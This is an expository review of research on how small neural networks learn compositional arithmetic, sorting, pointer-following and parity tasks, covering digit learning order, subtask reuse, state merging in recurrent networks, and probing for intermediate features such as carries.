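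Some variants did not learn the digits in the usual order. With either of two other methods of encoding token positions, the network learned the top three digits in that order but had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. A variant in which every available token could attend to every other began with the high digits but later became more accurate on units than on tens.

The network's wrong answers were usually close to the right ones, even while it was getting the lower digits wrong. Between steps 1,000 and 1,800, the errors spread over hundreds, and by about step 60,000 nearly all were within 20. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an approximation that gradually becomes more precise. A network that had learned exact column addition from the right could instead get the last digits right while being off by hundreds.

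When the network multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the units digit early while also learning the other digits from the highest down. This agrees with the per-digit curves of Qiu and colleagues, although their network had one layer and multiplied much shorter numbers.

### Explaining the order by mutual information

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network first learns whatever correlations between inputs and outputs are easiest to use, whether or not they correspond to steps of the school method. They call this correlational matching. To measure the correlations, they use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

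I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y | X) is its average entropy once X is known. If X is an input digit and Y an answer digit, I(X; Y) is the most that a network can lower its loss on Y by using X alone. It is zero when X says nothing about Y.

In a sum of four random numbers, the hundreds digit of one number gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer. If that hundreds digit is 0, the sum reaches 2,000 about 19% of the time, and if it is 9, about 81%. No single input digit gives any information about the hundreds, tens or units digit of the answer. For the units digit, even three of the four digits in the column leave all ten answers equally likely, because the fourth can shift the result to any value. As with parity, a network that uses only some of the relevant inputs can predict the units digit no better than chance.

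The lower digits of the answer are easier to predict given the carry out of their column. Suppose the carry out of the hundreds column is 0, so its two digits and the incoming carry add up to less than ten. If one of those digits is 7, the hundreds digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. If the outgoing carry were unknown, that digit could be anything from 0 to 9. Zhao and colleagues prove that, given the outgoing carry, each input digit has positive mutual information with the answer digit in the same column.

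They propose that learning then proceeds as follows:

1. The network learns to predict the thousands digit, which is also the carry out of the hundreds column.
2. Once it represents this carry, single input digits help it to predict the hundreds digit.
3. To predict the hundreds digit exactly, it needs the carry out of the tens column, which in turn helps with the tens digit.
4. The same process then leads from the tens digit to the units digit.

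This reverses the school method, in which one obtains the carry by working out the column.

To compare the account with training, Zhao and colleagues measured the mutual information between input digits and the network's predicted probabilities. For each answer digit, the mutual information rose to its level in the data at about the time the loss dropped and the network began to get that digit right. This match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any network that predicts a digit correctly must reproduce the mutual information in the data, regardless of why it learned that digit when it did. The researchers also supplied the carries for this calculation themselves, and acknowledge that it doesn't show how the network represents carries internally.

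The correlations in the data are better evidence because they don't depend on the network. They are strongest for the thousands digit in addition and for the first and last digits of the product in multiplication. A single digit of a factor partly predicts the units digit of the product, because an even multiplier always gives an even product and a multiplier of 5 gives a product ending in 0 or 5. This probably explains why the network learned the units digit early in multiplication but not in addition.

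### Taking away the thousands digit

If learning the lower digits depends on the thousands digit, removing the training signal for that digit should keep the network from learning them. Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random number from 0 to 3 and left the other three digits correct. The network wrote its answers in reverse, so the random digit came last and was never an input when the network predicted the others. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the network still did little better than chance on those three digits.

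Random labels also add noise to the gradients, which could have disrupted learning in general. To control for this, the researchers kept the correct thousands digit in the data but set its loss to zero, so the network was never trained to predict it. Error rates on the hundreds, tens and units still stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing, for all 800,000 steps, so the failure does not require noisy labels.

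The two experiments provide good evidence that training on the thousands digit helps this network learn the other digits, but they don't show that the carry is the reason. To predict the thousands digit, a network also has to find the hundreds column in each of the four numbers and represent which digits are larger than others, and both could help with the remaining digits. The units digit doesn't depend on any carry, so training on the thousands digit must help by changing the network's features, not by supplying a missing part of the calculation.

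Randomizing other digits gave mixed support for the proposed chain. When the hundreds digits were random, the network never learned the units and got more than 20% of the tens digits wrong. When the units digits were random, it easily learned all the higher ones. But it also learned the units when the tens were random, even though a strict chain requires learning the tens first. The account might still hold, because the hundreds digit sometimes depends on a carry that started in the units column, which could provide enough signal to learn the units.

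The order in which the network wrote the digits also mattered. When it wrote the highest digit first, random hundreds digits only delayed its learning of the lower digits. It learned the tens after about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000, and the units after about 200,000 instead of 40,000.

### Interference in comparison and sorting

Zhao and colleagues call it shattered compositionality when a network learns the parts of a task in reverse or in parallel. They apply the term most strongly when the parts interfere with one another. Their evidence for interference comes mainly from two other tasks.

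In the first task, the network sees two four-digit numbers and answers with >, < or =. A person would compare the first digits, move to the next pair of digits if they are equal, and answer "=" only if all four pairs match. Zhao and colleagues tested the network on numbers that differ in one position, such as 9157 and 1157. It learned to tell apart numbers that differ only in the thousands digit, got worse at this around step 200, and then recovered. It got worse while it was learning to answer "=", and they conclude that the three matching digits pushed it towards that answer.

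The training data make this mistake likely. A fifth of the examples were generated as identical pairs, while about one in 5,600 is a pair that differs only in the thousands digit. A network that answered "=" whenever the last three digits matched would almost always be right in training and always wrong on these test pairs. The temporary rise in error may therefore reflect a partial solution like this as much as a conflict between two skills.

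In the sorting task, the network arranges four numbers of three or four digits in increasing order. It first learned where to put the commas, which requires approximate information about the numbers' lengths. It then learned to order the digits in all four positions at about the same time, with the last position somewhat behind. Early in training, it often ordered numbers by comparing digits when it should have gone by length. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it would start with a 2, as if 2774 were the smallest. The error rate on such questions peaked at almost 80% around step 150 and then fell.

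Another type of error, which Zhao and colleagues call a mixing error, lasted to the end of training. The network sometimes combined parts of two input numbers into numbers that were not in the list. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, it could write 6582 and 6689, swapping the last digits. Mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of answers when the hundreds and units digits implied opposite orders, as in this example, and in 3.6% when they implied the same order, as in 6582 and 6689. The researchers take the difference as a sign that the comparisons at the two positions compete.

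A further test suggests that copying is part of the problem. Mixing errors disappeared when the tens digits differed, as in 6589 and 6672, even though the hundreds and units digits still differed too. This would happen if the network finds the next digit to copy by searching for the one it has just written. If both numbers had an 8 in the tens place, a network that had written 658 could continue with the units digit of either number, 9 or 2. Zhao and colleagues report that equal tens digits seem to be necessary for the errors, but they did not look inside the network for such a mechanism.

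The sorting results also depended heavily on the mix of training examples. A network trained on numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999 reached perfect accuracy on similar test questions. Yet it ordered last digits correctly only about 70% of the time when the first three digits matched, and it correctly sorted fewer than 10% of lists in which all four numbers had different lengths. Such lists are rare in uniform data, so these errors barely affected the average.

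### More terms in word problems

To look for similar weaknesses in language models, Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and added between one and six clauses to each. Each clause adds a term to the final sum, for example by describing another group of customers who buy DVDs. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions specialized in mathematics. All ten became less accurate with more clauses. The models sometimes left out a term or counted one twice, and the researchers compare these mistakes to the mixing errors in sorting.

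This is weak evidence that the language models share the small networks' problem. A model that made independent mistakes on 2% of terms would get 94% of three-term sums right and 83% of nine-term sums, even with no interference between skills. Some added clauses also depend on earlier ones, which lengthens the chain of reasoning. The ten models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so we can infer little about those systems from the size of the decline. The researchers write that the test doesn't prove that language models use the same mechanisms as their small networks.

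Training on written steps tested more directly whether reasoning helps. Zhao and colleagues had their small network group the four numbers' digits by column before giving the answer, which cut training from about 60,000 training steps to 10,000. Having it also write out each column's total cut this to 1,000. In both cases the network still learned the thousands digit first instead of following the school order, but with the column totals it learned the other three digits almost together.

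### Comparing the learning orders

The addition studies seem to disagree about which digit comes first:

| Study | Numbers added | Answer written | Layers | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | Two, five digits each | Highest digit first | 1 | Leading 0 or 1 fastest; units also learned well |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two, five digits each | Highest digit first | 1 | Units fastest |
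| Zhao and colleagues | Four, up to 999 | Either way | 6 | Highest to lowest |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two, up to 999 | Either way | 6 | Highest to lowest |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers group the questions. Quirke and Barez compare different questions about the same digit and find that carrying lags behind Base Add, while Zhao and colleagues compare digits over all questions and find that the hundreds come before the tens. The same network can learn the hundreds digit before the tens digit and, for each of them, improve first on questions without a carry.

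The final losses reported by Quirke and Barez generally increase from the highest digit to the lowest, apart from the units digit. They were below 0.001 for the two highest digits, 0.003, 0.008 and 0.046 for the next three, and 0.001 for the units. Final losses don't measure learning times, but they suggest that among digits that need a carry, the higher ones were easier for that network too.

The two setups still differ in where the units digit falls in the learning order. Neither the number of operands nor the direction of writing can fully explain this. A network adding four numbers has to combine four digits to get any units digit right, while one adding two numbers has to combine only two, but the two-number runs of Zhao and colleagues also went from high digits to low. They also tried both writing directions. The networks differ in depth, number length and training settings too. Quirke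 and Barez pad shorter numbers with zeros, which keeps every column in a fixed place, whereas Zhao and colleagues appear to leave the zeros out. None of the studies varies these factors one at a time between the two setups, so the cause is still unknown.

Papers also disagree about whether reversing the answers helps. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train on reversed answers because earlier work found them more effective, and Qiu and colleagues got higher accuracy with them in multiplication. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that networks learned faster with ordinary answers. These results are compatible if the benefit depends on the task. Reversal helps a shallow network with long carry chains, because the network can read the digits it has already written. In sums of four short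 numbers, a network using the ordinary order writes the thousands digit first, so the carry out of the hundreds column is available when it writes the hundreds digit.

Reversal and the extra layers may also explain why cascades caused fewer errors in Zhao and colleagues' networks. A six-layer network writing in reverse was right on 98% of two-number sums that came within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. Many of these sums contain long chains of nines.

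### One falling curve, several procedures

Researchers can plot a loss curve for Use Carry questions whether or not the network has a separate calculation for carries. Questions with a carry also require Base Add, so the network will usually learn them later, however it divides the work internally.

At least three procedures could explain a fall in the loss on these questions. The network might compute a carry and add it to the column's sum. It might instead look up the answer digit in a table indexed by the states of neighboring columns, without adding the carry as a separate step, as Quirke and Barez suppose their MLP does. Or it might estimate the size of the whole sum and read the digit off the estimate, which would fit the shrinking errors that Zhao and colleagues observed.

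Even the failure on 445 + 555 doesn't clearly distinguish between the last two. A network that reads only three columns misses the carry from the units, but a slightly low estimate would also give the wrong thousands digit, because the sum is exactly 1,000. Every long cascade has the same ambiguity, because a carry that passes through a chain of nines always brings the sum of the lower columns to a power of ten or just past it.

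Comparing 445 + 555 with 444 + 555, which equals 999 and has no carries, would be more informative. A network that uses only three columns and ignores any carry from farther right should always get the thousands digit right for 444 + 555 and wrong for 445 + 555. A network that relies on an imprecise estimate should make mistakes on both. Plotting the loss separately for each sum in such pairs would distinguish these two procedures, but showing that a network represents a carry requires probing its activations.

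## Experiments that supply subtasks or change the architecture

Training on examples of the parts can make a composed task learnable. Networks learned a 16-bit composite parity only when the training data also included its four-bit parts, and the theorem on easy-to-hard data shows a similar benefit from training on shorter compositions. But in other experiments, networks that had learned every part still needed about as many examples of the whole task as networks that had never seen the parts.

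There are three possible explanations when a network fails to compose subtasks:

- The architecture cannot express the procedure, so no choice of weights would make a network of that depth and width carry it out.
- Training does not find the procedure, although suitable weights exist.
- The data reward a shortcut, such as memorizing, which answers the training questions but fails on new ones.

A network can have low test accuracy for different reasons. If another network with the same architecture succeeds after different training, the architecture can express the procedure. If a network fits its training questions and fails on new ones, it has probably learned a shortcut.

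### Following pointers through a list of words

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, tested whether transformers reuse subtasks they have learned. One of their tasks, Pointer Execution's Neighbor or PEN, uses lists of short strings such as

ab xy cd1ef gh2ij ab3cd kl4mn

The solver starts at ab and writes the word to its right, xy. It then finds the word that begins with ab, ab3cd, and writes the word to its right, kl4mn. Since ab3cd ends in cd, the solver next finds cd1ef and writes gh2ij. No word begins with ef, so the answer is xy kl4mn gh2ij.

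After writing kl4mn, a network can find the next word by going to the word on its left in the list, matching that word's last two letters, and moving one word to the right. Each of these operations has its own subtask. Copying a list requires moving right, copying it in reverse requires moving left, and a task called Pointer Execution requires writing the matched words. A fourth subtask, close to the full task, requires writing both the matched words and their neighbors. The real lists are longer than this example and include misleading matches between the words in the answer, so a network that doesn't move left before matching follows the wrong chain.

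Thomm and colleagues trained transformers with 150 million parameters from random starting weights, using the architecture of the LLaMA language models. The training data mixed PEN with its subtasks, and a label at the start of each example identified the task. The networks learned copying and reverse copying from 20,000 examples each, Pointer Execution from 60,000 and the fourth subtask from 100,000. With 100,000 examples of PEN itself, accuracy on PEN was zero. Larger amounts gave these results:

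| PEN examples | Accuracy with subtasks | Accuracy without subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 93% | 74% |
| 750,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 98% |

Thomm and colleagues describe a million examples as roughly ten times what the subtasks needed together. That is right for the three basic subtasks, but the factor is five when the fourth is included. They also conclude that the subtasks brought no significant benefit. The figures at 500,000 examples suggest the subtasks may have helped somewhat, but each figure comes from a single run, and the difference disappears with more data.

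Three other tasks gave similar results:

- In the highest-subsequence-sum task, the network chooses numbers from a list so that their total is as large as possible and no two are neighbors. For 3, 5, 4 the answer is 7. One can solve this by moving along the list and keeping a running best total, and the subtask was to write out these totals. The network learned the subtask from 25,000 examples but needed 200,000 for the whole task. At each of four data sizes, its accuracy with and without the subtask differed by at most one percentage point.
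- A second pointer task asks for the matched words in reverse order, each with a number that depends on how many matches came before and how many of them went left. The three subtasks took 230,000 examples together. A network trained on the whole task alone needed two million to reach 98%.
- In multiplication, the subtasks were multiplying by a single digit and adding. With 1.6 million examples of the whole task, accuracy was only 77%, with or without the subtasks.

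The sum task provides the clearest evidence that the networks did not reuse what they had learned, because the two sets of accuracies are almost identical. Multiplication is a less direct test because long multiplication also requires shifting the partial products before adding them, which none of the subtasks taught.

The architecture can express a procedure for PEN, since the networks learned the task when they had enough data. Thomm and colleagues provide further evidence with a smaller network of 28 million parameters, which they also trained to predict the current word of the answer and the word to its left in the list. These two extra predictions were read out halfway and three-quarters of the way through its layers. This network reached 98% accuracy with 300,000 examples, while the larger one, trained on the same number without the extra targets, got nothing right. The larger network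 therefore failed because training did not find the procedure from those examples. No run succeeded on multiplication, so these experiments cannot show whether the architecture is unable to express a procedure for it or training failed to find one.

The traps in PEN rule out some shortcuts, but a network can still memorize the fixed training set. In a theorem that accompanies the experiments, Thomm and colleagues prove that, for some families of problems, a feedforward network that memorizes its examples and then stops improving needs far more data than an ideal learner. The proof constructs problems whose solutions take longer to compute than the training does. It doesn't show that PEN is one of them, and a simple search program found the PEN procedure from a single example. The program had the advantage of built-in operations for moving left, matching and moving right, which the networks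 had to learn.

Learning a subtask after the full task was easier than the reverse. A network that had already learned PEN reached 92% on PEN's fourth subtask after 8,000 further examples and 99% after 50,000, half as many as it took from scratch. Thomm and colleagues suggest that the finished procedure may be partly compositional even though the network did not learn it by composing subtasks. They also trained a transformer with the same weights in every layer, which could in principle use one matching operation at every depth. It needed about as much data for the second pointer task as the ordinary transformer did.

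They then tried prompting large language models. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro got no PEN questions right, whether the prompt contained examples, a description of the task or worked solutions. GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 70% when given a description of the task and asked to reason step by step. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

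The composite parity results of 2025 limit how far one can generalize from these experiments. In that study, the control bits indicated which parts to combine, but the label for PEN contained no such information about copying or matching. This difference may explain why the parts helped in one study and not the other, though the studies also differ in architecture and tasks.

### Subtasks in the same context

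The subtask examples may also help more when they appear next to the composed task. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing which examples share a sequence. The composed task is the double exponential b^(a^x) mod 59. The values of a and b change between sequences, so the network has to infer the function from pairs of x and the answer in its input, which is known as in-context learning.

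In a smaller case, with 7 in place of 59, let a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2. Then a^x is 9, and 5⁹ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Because the remainders of the powers of 5 repeat every six steps, 5⁹ can be replaced by 5³, where 3 is 9 mod 6. But a single-exponential example, a^x mod 7, gives 9 mod 7, which is 2. The network therefore can't feed the answer to one subtask into the other. It can use the single-exponential examples to find a and b, but then has to compute a^x mod 6 as the intermediate result.

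In the curriculum condition, each sequence of 24 pairs contained m examples of a^x, then m examples of b^x, then n examples of the double exponential. The comparison networks also trained on single exponentials, but never in the same sequence as the double exponential. Lee and colleagues matched the total weight of each task in the loss. All the networks were eight-layer transformers. The test used combinations of a and b that had not occurred in training, although each value had occurred in other combinations.

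Networks trained with the curriculum made few errors on the first double-exponential question in a test sequence, before the sequence had included any example of that function. The comparison networks could only guess at this point because the sequence had not yet included any information about a or b. The end of the sequence gives a fairer comparison, because the comparison networks had by then seen up to 23 double-exponential examples. Their errors had leveled off, but they still made more than the curriculum networks. Both groups were fairly accurate overall, so the curriculum made the learned solution more reliable but was not necessary for learning the task.

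Lee and colleagues then trained linear probes to read b and the intermediate result a^x mod 58 from the network's activations while it answered double-exponential questions. With ten examples of each subtask and four of the whole task, the probes could read both values, most accurately in layers five and six of the eight. This would fit a procedure that computes the intermediate result in earlier layers and uses it in later ones. The probes were much less accurate in the comparison group. Lee and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because it doesn't establish that the network uses the values.

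A test with mismatched sequences gives more direct evidence that the networks use the subtask examples. In these sequences, the single-exponential examples came from one pair of values and the double-exponential examples from another. Networks trained with four or eight double-exponential examples at the end of each sequence failed on this test, and they did not improve as they saw more correct examples from the second pair. They evidently relied on the earlier single-exponential examples, although the unfamiliar kind of sequence could explain part of the failure.

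With four examples of each subtask and 16 of the whole task, errors on mismatched sequences decreased slightly with more examples. The probes could read the intermediate result at the first double-exponential question, when the network had seen only subtask examples, but much less well afterward. The network seems to have composed the subtasks for the first answer and then relied more on inferring the double exponential directly from examples of it.

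The order of learning supports the same conclusion. With 16 composed examples, the loss on the last double-exponential question fell before the network had learned the single exponentials, and the loss on the first question fell soon after. With four, both losses fell at almost the same time, and only after the network had learned the single exponentials.

Whether a network composed the subtasks depended on how the training data was arranged, since the architecture was the same in all conditions. When a sequence contains enough examples of the double function, a network can lower its loss without using the parts. This alternative worked on most new combinations, but it reduces the pressure to learn to compose.

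### How a recurrent network learns parity for any length

A shortcut can also fit the training data perfectly and fail completely on other data. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies this with streaming parity, in which a recurrent network reads a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. The network has to learn an update that still works after many repetitions. Unlike in sparse parity, it doesn't have to find the relevant positions, because every bit counts.

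The network had one recurrent layer with 100 units and was trained on all strings of up to ten bits, about 2,000 in total. While its training loss fell, its loss on longer strings hardly changed at first. Then that loss dropped at the same time for every length tested, from 25 to 10,000 bits.

To see what had changed, van Rossem and Saxe treated the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol. They recorded the hidden vector after each training string and counted two vectors as the same state if they were almost equal. The network had few states early in training, because the small starting weights gave similar vectors for all strings. The number of states then grew until each string had its own, which amounts to a lookup table arranged as a tree. Around the time the training loss reached zero, many of these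 states merged, and the network began to generalize.

The table shows the effect for a smaller case in which training strings have at most two bits. Each letter stands for a separate state, and "untrained" means a state that no training string reaches.

| Bits read | State before merging | Next state if another 1 follows | State after merging | Next state if another 1 follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
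| none | A | C | even | odd |
| 0 | B | E | even | odd |
| 1 | C | G | odd | even |
| 00 | D | untrained | even | odd |
| 01 | E | untrained | odd | even |
| 10 | F | untrained | odd | even |
| 11 | G | untrained | even | odd |

Before merging, the network answers all the training strings correctly, but a third bit takes it to a state where the output is arbitrary. After merging, a 1 switches between the two states and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. Every further bit leads to a state the network already handles correctly, so the string's length no longer matters. The trained network kept many more than two states, but a standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced its automaton to these two.

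The states merge even though nothing in the loss rewards correct answers on longer strings. Suppose the strings 01 and 10 have nearby hidden vectors and the network already gives the right output for 01. Because the output changes smoothly with the hidden vector, moving the vector for 10 toward the one for 01 also corrects the output for 10. The two strings require the same answer after any continuation, so nothing pushes their vectors apart again. Strings that need different answers have to stay separate. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in each pair had the same future outputs.

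Van Rossem and Saxe modeled two nearby states and derived a rough condition for pairs that agree in this way to merge:

C < N · G^(n − m)

N is the number of continuations that the two strings share in the training data, n is the length of the shortest shared continuation, and m is the length of the shorter string. G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances between hidden vectors, and C is an unknown constant. If G is 0.5 and n is zero, G^(n − m) is 4 for two-bit strings and 256 for eight-bit strings. Longer strings should therefore merge first, and merging should require enough data and small enough starting weights. The derivation treats each pair of strings separately and ignores the weights that all states share, but the experimental results matched these predictions.

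When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the starting weights, they found a sharp boundary between networks that performed at chance on strings of 100 bits and networks that made no errors. All of the networks had fitted the training data, so their training loss did not show which had learned a lookup tree and which had learned a general procedure. They also shared the same architecture, which could express the general procedure. The networks that failed had learned a shortcut that causes no errors on short strings.

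Tests up to 10,000 bits can't prove that a network is correct for every length. The argument for unlimited generalization also relies on treating nearly equal vectors as exactly equal. However, the same pattern appeared with tanh units and in tasks based on random automata with up to seven states, so it is not limited to parity.

The account applies less well to transformers, which have no single update that returns the network to an earlier state. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden vectors. They did find merging in the attention patterns, but the number of states depended heavily on how close two patterns had to be to be treated as one.

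### Width, depth and number of steps

Parity is a special case of composing elements of a group. A group is a set of reversible operations, such as the permutations of a few objects, where doing one operation and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) calculated what different networks need to compose k elements in order. Adding k numbers modulo 10 is an example in which the order doesn't matter.

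An MLP with one hidden layer has to combine all k elements at once. Each hidden neuron applies a function to a weighted sum of the inputs, but the task requires products of them. With two inputs, squares are enough, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. With k inputs, the same method uses kth powers of the sum under different combinations of plus and minus signs, and there are 2^(k−1) combinations to cover. No smaller number of kth powers can produce the product. For addition modulo p, a sufficient number of neurons is

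(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊p/2⌋,

where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. Adding two numbers modulo 10 takes 30 neurons by this formula, and adding 16 takes about 2.8 million.

Deeper and recurrent networks can avoid this growth because composition is associative, meaning the result doesn't depend on how one groups the elements. A recurrent network can keep a running product and multiply it by one new element at each step. A deep MLP can compose neighboring pairs in its first hidden layer, then pairs of those results in the next layer, and so on.

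| Network | Depth or steps | Width |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with one hidden layer | 1 hidden layer | grows exponentially with k |
| Recurrent network | k − 1 updates | does not depend on k |
| Deep MLP | log₂k hidden layers | proportional to k |
| Transformer | on the order of log k layers, or a fixed number for some groups | larger if the number of layers is fixed |

For 16 numbers modulo 10, the recurrent network could reuse the 30-neuron solution for two numbers at each of 15 updates. The deep MLP would need four hidden layers, the widest with 240 neurons.

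Only the result for networks with one hidden layer comes with a detailed account of training. Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 of these networks to add between two and six numbers, and the width at which training succeeded roughly followed the formula. Narrower networks often found partial solutions with a fairly low loss. The algebra shows that width is a limit, which failed runs alone would not show because the cause could be training. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of an architecture that cannot express the exact procedure, at least with the polynomial activation functions in the proof.

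The loss of these networks also fell in stages, but the stages did not correspond to composing two elements, then three, and so on. For modular addition, the network learned one frequency at a time, much as a sound can be built from pure tones. After the first few stages, it approximated the complete sum rather than computing an exact sum of the first few numbers. Matching each drop in the loss to one of the successive additions would therefore misidentify what the network had learned.

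For the recurrent and deep networks, Marchetti and colleagues constructed suitable weights by hand and did not prove that training finds them. Trained recurrent networks learned separate frequency components one at a time, and their recurrent weights mostly kept these components apart, as in the construction. The researchers call this partial evidence. The streaming parity experiment provides stronger evidence that training can find a step-by-step procedure, but only for a group with two elements.

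Marchetti and colleagues drew on earlier theoretical work rather than running experiments with transformers. In that work, composing pairs in parallel takes a number of layers that grows with log k, like the doubling procedure for hidden permutations. A fixed number of layers is enough for groups that break down into simpler commutative ones, if the network is wide enough. For parity, for example, attention can average all the bits at once, which gives the number of ones if the length is known, and an MLP can then determine whether that number is odd. Permutations of five or more objects don't break down in this way.

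These constructions don't establish which procedure a trained transformer will use. It could compose pairs in parallel or compose one step per layer. Because its number of layers is fixed, the procedure affects how long a list it can handle. Composing pairs in parallel requires one more layer each time the list doubles in length, while composing one step per layer requires one more for each new element.

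## Probing for intermediate results while the loss is flat

In binary addition, a network can learn to compute carries without much change in its loss, because each answer bit is the XOR of two input bits and a carry. To find out whether a network has learned anything about carries while its loss is flat, researchers train linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict one chosen quantity from the network's activations. Probes test for a specific intermediate result, unlike the weight changes that Barak and colleagues measured during a parity plateau.

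### A probe for the carry

Naidu and colleagues write binary numbers with the lowest bit first, so 6 + 3 = 9 becomes 011 + 110 = 1001. The second column is 1 + 1, which gives the answer bit 0 and a carry of 1. Once the network has received this 0, it needs the carry to predict the third answer bit. A probe for the carry therefore uses the residual stream at the position of the second answer bit. The procedure has five steps:

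1. Run the trained network on 10,000 sums that it has not seen before, and save the vector x at one token position after one layer.
2. Find weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·x + b) predicts the carry as well as possible. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the probe with the lowest loss on the 10,000 sums.
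4. Measure that probe's loss on 1,000 other sums.
5. Do the same for a network whose weights are still random.

Carries are 0 or 1 about equally often, so a probe that finds no information about them has a loss near 0.69 nats. A comparison with a random network is also necessary, because even a random network passes on some information about its input that a probe can use. Only an improvement over the random network can be a result of training.

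### Ten tasks and 18,544 training runs

Naidu and colleagues trained transformers on ten tasks. Two of them are the addition and multiplication of binary numbers. Five involve graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, topological sorting and minimum spanning trees. The other three are:

- Majority of majorities, which splits a bit string into four groups, finds the more common bit in each, and then finds the more common of these four results.
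- Maximum subarray, which asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum.
- Activity selection, which asks for as many activities as possible whose times don't overlap.

For each task, the researchers set compute budgets ranging from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and up to 10¹⁶ for multiplication. At each budget, they trained networks with many combinations of size, batch size and learning rate and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. This took between 1,316 and 3,565 runs per task and 18,544 in total.

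Six tasks showed a clear transition as the budget grew. The best loss stayed roughly constant over a wide range of budgets and then dropped to almost zero in four of them: majority of majorities, addition, activity selection and maximum subarray. In the other two, multiplication and breadth-first search, it declined slowly at first and then steeply. More of the graph tasks showed a transition when the researchers fixed the network's size and varied only the amount of data. Addition had a transition at every input length they tried, but maximum subarray had one only for lists of more than 16 numbers.

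Each point on these curves is a separate network trained to completion, so "before the transition" means "with a smaller budget", not "earlier in training". Naidu and colleagues therefore also followed individual runs, which showed similar sudden drops.

### Quiet and loud features

The researchers then probed for intermediate results of standard algorithms. They call a feature quiet if a probe can read it before the task loss drops, and loud if it becomes readable during or after the drop.

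| Task | Feature | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Carry needed for the next answer bit | Quiet |
| Addition, multiplication | First operand: the first number's bit in the next column | Listed as both |
| Breadth-first search | Queue: points found but not yet visited | Quiet |
| Breadth-first search | Adjacency list: neighbors of the current point | Loud |
| Maximum subarray | Whether the previous number is negative | Quiet |
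| Maximum subarray | Largest sum of a stretch ending at the current number | Loud |
| Activity selection | Start time that belongs to a finish time | Loud |

In multiplication, the carries are those from the last addition of partial products.

Probes could read quiet features both in networks trained with small compute budgets and during the flat part of individual runs. This is good evidence that a network's activations can change usefully while its loss hardly moves. Naidu and colleagues attribute the delayed drop in loss to the tasks being all-or-nothing, since getting a few carries right doesn't prevent errors in the answer.

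The features differ in how much computation they require. The network only has to retrieve the first operand, or the sign of the previous number, from the input. Gopalani and Hu similarly found that their network was learning where to attend during its plateau. Carries and queues require the network to combine several inputs, so finding them would be stronger evidence that it is building an algorithm.

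The results for breadth-first search don't follow the textbook order. The standard algorithm adds a point's unvisited neighbors to the queue, so it needs the adjacency list first, but the queue was a quiet feature and the adjacency list was a loud one. (The paper's closing discussion, however, gives adjacency as an example of something learned during the flat period.) The network may use a different procedure, or the queue may be easier to predict than it seems. Points that the network has already written can't be in the queue, and after the last point the queue is always empty. A probe could therefore predict the queue well near the end of the answer even if the network did no search. This might explain why the queue became readable at late positions first, whereas in the other tasks with quiet features early positions came first.

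### Removing a direction

To test whether the networks use the quiet features, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the residual stream. The probe for the carry gives a probability of one half when w·x + b = 0. They replaced x with the nearest vector that satisfies this equation:

x* = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). Then w·x + b = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² = 25, so x* = (3, 4) − 0.8 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score at x* is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. The component of x perpendicular to w stays the same, so this is the smallest change that puts x on the probe's decision boundary. The researchers made this change at every answer position, each time at the layer where the probe worked best.

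Any change to a network's activations might disrupt it, so they also removed random directions, averaging over 32 trials. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the network lost from removing the feature than from removing a random direction.

| Feature removed in addition | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 41.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| First operand | 0 | 92.7 | 6.4 |

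Removing the queue in breadth-first search lowered performance by 43.6 points. In 16-bit multiplication, removing the carry lowered performance by 20.3 points, and removing the first operand made almost no difference. Removing the sign of the previous number in maximum subarray lowered performance by 4.1 points.

Removing a random direction left the addition networks' accuracy at or very near 100%, so the damage depends on which direction one removes. But this is a weak control, because most random directions in a large vector space contain little that the network uses, whereas a probe finds a direction along which the activations vary with the task. A stricter control would remove a direction with equally large variation but no connection to carries.

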